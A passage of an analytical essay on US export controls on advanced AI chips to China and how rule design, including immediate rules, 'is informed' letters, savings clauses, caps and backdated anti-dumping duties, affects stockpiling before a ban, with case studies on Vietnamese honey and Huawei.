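Companies also order more than they buy during a shortage, so Nvidia's deliveries over the next year will be a better guide. If orders fall sharply without any new rule, the companies were probably preparing for a ban. For now, ordinary demand seems to better explain most of the 3 million cards, though fear of another ban may have brought some orders forward by a few months.

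### What was pending in early December 2026

Chinese buyers had several signs that more controls might follow. In the November rule, BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond by restricting their exports to the United States, requiring new licences for chips, lowering their status in the export control system, or adding the people and firms involved to the Entity List. The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the five that now need licences, after consulting other officials. If a data centre operator in a country next to Malaysia or Thailand plans to buy advanced chips, it therefore has reason to order them soon.

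Congress also wanted more. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reported predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's chip policy.

New legislation would not necessarily cause a rush to buy chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report breaches of export controls. It would make smuggling riskier but not restrict legal purchases, so lawful buyers would have no reason to hurry. A bill that banned the H200 or the RTX Pro 5500 could cause a rush, because buyers could follow it through Congress for months before it became law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress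 begins, will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. The rule is already in force, but BIS could change its terms after that date. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold and the way the rule adds up linked data centres to be central issues. Cloud companies will presumably ask for a higher threshold, and members of Congress may want a lower one. A Chinese firm that rents 500 H100s is below the current threshold if it is its data centre's only Chinese customer, but it can't tell whether a revision would tighten or loosen the rule. Larger users will know sooner how the rule affects them, because their providers need licences by 17 February.

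## How rules are written to limit a rush

How much Chinese firms can buy before the next chip control takes effect depends partly on how BIS writes the rule. A government can shorten the time between announcing a restriction and enforcing it, or limit what sellers may ship in that time. If the restriction is a duty, the government can also collect it on goods imported before the duty took effect.

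### Rules that take effect at once

BIS can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule of November 2026 took effect on the day it was published. The Huawei rule of May 2020 took effect on 15 May, four days before its formal publication, according to Skadden.

A rule that takes effect immediately gives no official warning, but outsiders often hear about such rules early because several departments usually have a say in them. The law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* called the November 2026 rule "long-awaited". In May 2020, the law firm Skadden already understood that BIS had considered further restrictions but lacked support from the Defense Department and the White House. BIS extended the existing rule three months later.

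### "Is informed" letters

BIS can act faster still by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before shipping certain goods to certain customers or countries. The requirement begins when the company receives the letter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting Diversion Risks*. BIS also states in the letter how it will judge applications, with policies ranging from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, according to Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024).

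Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports that BIS has used these private letters more often in recent years, and probably used one to restrict Nvidia's H20. The government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025).

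Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April. It had not warned at least some of its major customers, according to *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025), a Reuters report in The Financial Express. Those customers may have feared a ban since January, but they had no final week to stockpile chips.

The surprise left Nvidia with unsold stock. The company expected to write off up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. An analyst quoted in Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* doubted that Nvidia could sell such a weak chip elsewhere.

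A letter binds only the company that receives it, so this method works best when there are few sellers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that the April restriction also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. If ten companies had sold similar chips, BIS would have had to write to all of them at once or leave buyers an alternative.

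### Short savings clauses and caps

The scope of a savings clause matters as much as its length. The 30-day clause of November 2026 covered only goods already on their way. Huawei's 120-day clause covered only chips already in production, and BIS included it to limit the harm to foreign chip factories. In both cases, buyers could not add to the exempt goods after reading the rule.

In December 2024, by contrast, sellers of high-bandwidth memory could keep taking orders for four weeks. Suppose a supplier ships 100 units a month and each shipment takes two weeks to arrive. An exemption for goods in transit covers about 50 units. If the supplier may instead ship freely for a month, it can ship all the stock in its warehouse.

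If a government has to give notice, it can cap sales in the meantime. The American order of August 1941 set such a cap by limiting exports of some oil products to Japan to usual or pre-war quantities. BIS set no such cap on memory in 2024. Samsung's earlier sales to China averaged at most about half a million stacks a month over nine months. A cap at that level would have cut its sales in the last four weeks from 7 million stacks to about half a million, enough for roughly 60,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips instead of 875,000.

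The cap would have to take effect the day it was announced, or buyers would rush to buy before it started. It would also need a baseline from before the first rumours and a way to divide the allowance among sellers.

The 50 per cent limit on H200 sales to China caps the total an exporter can ship, but not how quickly it can ship it. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the limit compares the total processing power sent to China with the total sent to US customers since the exporter began selling the chip commercially. An exporter that had already sold a million chips in the United States could therefore, with licences, send 500,000 to China in one month.

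### Critical circumstances in anti-dumping law

Duties allow a stronger remedy than any of these. A foreign firm dumps a good by selling it abroad for less than its fair value, and an anti-dumping duty makes up the difference. American producers can petition the Commerce Department and the US International Trade Commission (USITC) for one. Commerce decides whether dumping has occurred, and the USITC decides whether the imports harm an American industry.

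The duty normally applies from the day Commerce publishes its preliminary finding, which may come many months after the petition. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that handles these cases, warns that importers could use that time to stockpile. Because of this risk, the law has since 1979 allowed the government to backdate the duty by up to 90 days in "critical circumstances".

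Commerce first has to find that the product has a history of harmful dumping, or that importers knew or should have known about the dumping and the harm. It can infer knowledge from the dumping margin, the amount by which the price falls short of fair value. The U.S. Court of International Trade describes a 25 per cent margin as the standard test. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AD Manual Chapter 10* (1998) gives a threshold of 15 per cent for sales through the exporter's American affiliate.

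Commerce must also find "massive imports" over a "relatively short period". Under eCFR's *Critical circumstances*, imports must normally have risen by at least 15 per cent compared with the preceding period of similar length. The short period usually starts when the case begins and lasts at least three months. If importers expected the case before it began, Commerce can start counting from that earlier time. Otherwise, purchases prompted by a rumour would raise the baseline and hide the surge.

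The commission then decides whether these imports are likely to "undermine seriously" the effect of the duty. It considers their timing and volume, any rapid rise in inventories and other relevant facts. The government can backdate the final duty only if both agencies find against the importers.

Article 10.6 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement (*GATT 1994 Article VI*) also allows backdated duties, under conditions much like the American ones and with the same 90-day limit. Article 10.8 forbids backdating them to before the investigation opened.

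The agreement also guarantees importers some notice, because a government may not impose provisional duties until 60 days after it opens an investigation. Backdating can cover the whole investigation if the government imposes them within 90 days, but if it takes longer, importers can bring in goods for a time without risking backdated duties.

### Vietnamese honey in 2021

American honey producers filed a petition against Vietnam and other countries in April 2021, according to the appeal court's judgment in *Sweet Harvest Foods v. United States*, published on FindLaw.

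| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Producers file the petition |
| 11 May 2021 | Commerce opens its investigation |
| 25 August 2021 | Start of the duty after backdating |
| 23 November 2021 | Commerce publishes its preliminary finding, the normal start of the duty |
| 3 December 2021 | Producers allege critical circumstances |
| 13 January 2022 | Commerce publishes a preliminary finding of critical circumstances |
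| June 2022 | Commerce issues the final order |

An importer who brought in honey in September 2021 therefore learned four months later that it might owe duty on it.

The commission compared the six months up to April 2021 with the six months after. Imports from Vietnam rose 83 per cent, from 48.0 million to 87.9 million pounds. The monthly figures below are calculated from the growth rates it published.

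| Month in 2021 | Imports from Vietnam (million pounds) | Backdated duty |
|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | No |
| May | 6 | No |
| June | 7 | No |
| July | 14 | No |
| August | 27 | From 25 August |
| September and October together | 34 | Yes |

Importers' sales of Vietnamese honey within the United States rose only 2.8 per cent from a year earlier, while their inventories nearly tripled. Honey keeps for years, so they could store it. The commission concluded that importers had deliberately rushed the honey in before the 90-day period over which the duty could be backdated. If August's imports arrived evenly through the month, about 48 million of the 87.9 million pounds still escaped the duty.

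Passing the 15 per cent threshold is not enough for a duty to be backdated. In the Argentine honey case, Commerce also found critical circumstances, and importers' inventories rose by 274 per cent. But the commission refused to backdate the duty because imports had been rising since January, monthly volumes had stayed within a narrow range and prices had gone up.

Importers of Vietnamese honey argued that they had sold much of their extra stock before the final order. Judge Gordon (2023) rejected their challenge in *Sweet Harvest Foods v. United States*. The appeal court agreed in October 2025, holding that protection should have begun in November 2021. After that date, extra honey could reduce demand for American honey whether an importer or a customer was storing it.

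### Do backdated duties deter early buying?

The surge from Vietnam happened even though the law on backdating was more than 40 years old. Importers of small engines from China also rushed, and a court upheld the finding against them in March 2023, according to Trade Law Daily's *CIT Says ITC Legally Retroactively Applied AD/CV Duties Given Imports Surge* (2023). In the honey case, the threat may have brought the rush forward more than it reduced its size. Imports fell after August, but in September and October they were still higher than in any month before August.

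These cases are a biased sample, because where the threat of backdated duties worked, the commission would have no surge to investigate. A better test would cover all anti-dumping cases and check whether imports usually drop at the start of the period that backdated duties could cover.

From 2018, the European Union gave companies three weeks' notice of provisional duties. To discourage a rush, EU law required the European Commission to register imports during that time where possible. The Commission could also raise the final duty to make up for stockpiling, according to EU Monitor.

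The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1173* (2020) reviewed 12 investigations, counting each exporting country separately. Imports rose during the notice period in only two. Imports of glass fibre fabrics from China, on which the Commission had announced it would not impose provisional duties, rose 16 per cent. Imports of glass fibre products from Egypt, which did face a duty, rose 38 per cent. The Commission therefore extended the notice period to four weeks.

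The review is good evidence that three weeks' notice seldom caused a rush, but it doesn't show that registration prevented one. In six of the investigations, the Commission told importers that it would impose no provisional duty, and imports still fell in five of the six. Importers may have stocked up earlier in the investigation or already changed suppliers. Three weeks is also too short to order and ship most goods from Asia.

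### Why an export control cannot reach back

Backdating a duty works because the government can still collect from the importer. Customs leaves the final bill open and holds a deposit, so it can charge more later. But an export control is meant to keep goods from the buyer, and a new rule cannot bring back a chip that has already reached Beijing legally. The US Constitution forbids the government to criminalize a sale that was legal when it was made, and fining the seller would still leave the buyer with the chip.

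BIS can, however, control what happens to the goods next. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even by a company that had no part in the original sale. A Malaysian data centre that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before it rents most of them to Chinese firms. Data centres that want more American chips have a strong reason to comply, but the rule may have less effect on a Chinese company that runs its own chips at home, because it may never need to transfer them.

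A government can also make a stockpile less useful by cutting off repairs and software. When BIS extended Huawei's temporary licence for this support in May 2020, it warned companies to prepare for the licence to end.

### The case for surprise

Supporters of surprise argue that a government shouldn't give buyers time to defeat its rule. Congress wrote the law on critical circumstances to stop exporters "circumventing the intent of the law" during an investigation. BIS gave a similar reason for the form of its 2022 and 2023 chip rules. The argument for surprise is stronger for export controls than for duties because an export control cannot be backdated.

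Notice also gives opponents time to stop a rule. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, in January 2025, but its restrictions were not due to start until mid-May. Companies and allied governments protested, and on 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). The change of president probably mattered more than the delay, though the rule's supporters could reasonably blame the delay.

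### The case for notice

Opponents of the Diffusion Rule can use the same history to argue for advance notice, because the delay let the government drop a rule it thought harmful before companies had to obey it. The reasons given for notice in European legislation are transparency and predictability. Companies receive the calculations behind a planned duty and have three working days to point out errors.

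When a rule is issued as an interim final rule, companies must follow any mistakes in it until they are corrected. A data centre that objects to the threshold in the November 2026 rule, for example, must comply with it in the meantime. Advance notice also gives companies time to end contracts without leaving goods in ports or half-finished in factories.

When several governments negotiate a control, they may be unable to avoid giving buyers advance notice. They have to consult their own ministries and companies, and some must publish or debate a measure before it becomes law. The talks can take months and may leak. A government acting alone can move faster, but sellers in other countries may then supply replacements for the banned goods. Letting buyers stockpile for a few months can weaken a control less than letting them buy from a foreign supplier for years.

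Surprise also gives buyers a reason to hold more stock all the time. Suppose a ban could come without warning, with a probability of q each month. A spare part then waits an average of 1/q months for the ban, and another k months until the firm needs it. With the break-even rule's holding cost h and extra value t, the most stock worth keeping is

k = t / h − 1 / q

If t is 100 per cent, h is 2.5 per cent and q is 5 per cent, the firm should keep 20 months' supply at all times. If the part loses value faster, so that h is 5 per cent, the firm should keep no reserve. Frequent surprises should therefore lead firms to keep large reserves of memory or spare parts, but not of processors that soon become outdated. If firms could rely on enough notice to stock up, they would not need a permanent reserve.

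China's sudden control on rare earth magnets may have led buyers to stockpile, since exports later rose above their level before the control. If a government repeatedly imposes controls without warning, each one may do less damage than the last.

### Do early sales defeat a control or only delay it?

Critics of the gap in the 2024 memory rule argue that it let Huawei buy the memory the rule was supposed to deny it. The usual reply is that stocks run out, so early sales only postpone the shortage. Commissioner David Johanson similarly argued in his dissent in the honey case that buyers had used up the extra honey before the final order, so it could no longer compete with American honey. The majority answered that the extra honey would hold down prices until people had eaten it.

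For goods that a buyer uses up, the most important comparison is between how long the stock lasts and how long the buyer needs to find a substitute.

| Stock | How long it lasted or could have lasted after the control | Time until a domestic substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's main base-station chips | About 24 months | At least 22 months |
| Huawei's phone processors | About 9 months | About 35 months |
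| China's high-bandwidth memory | 12 to 21 months | More than 23 months |

Early purchases may have nearly defeated the control on base-station chips. Stocks of phone processors and memory ran short well before Chinese factories could make replacements, which supports the view that early purchases only delayed the control's effect.

But Huawei turned the memory into AI processors, which will keep working for years after the stockpiled memory runs out. The control eventually limited how many more processors Huawei could make, but it did not affect those already made. Finished Nvidia chips that Chinese firms bought before a ban also keep working. Judging the effect of a gap in the rules also requires knowing how many of these chips Chinese firms would have obtained anyway, through smuggling or from other suppliers.

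How much a delay matters also depends on when the government needs the control to work. If American officials mainly wanted to slow Chinese AI development in 2025 and 2026, the stockpiled memory delayed the control's effect for at least half of that period. A delay of one or two years matters much less if they wanted to limit China's chip production over the next 20 years.
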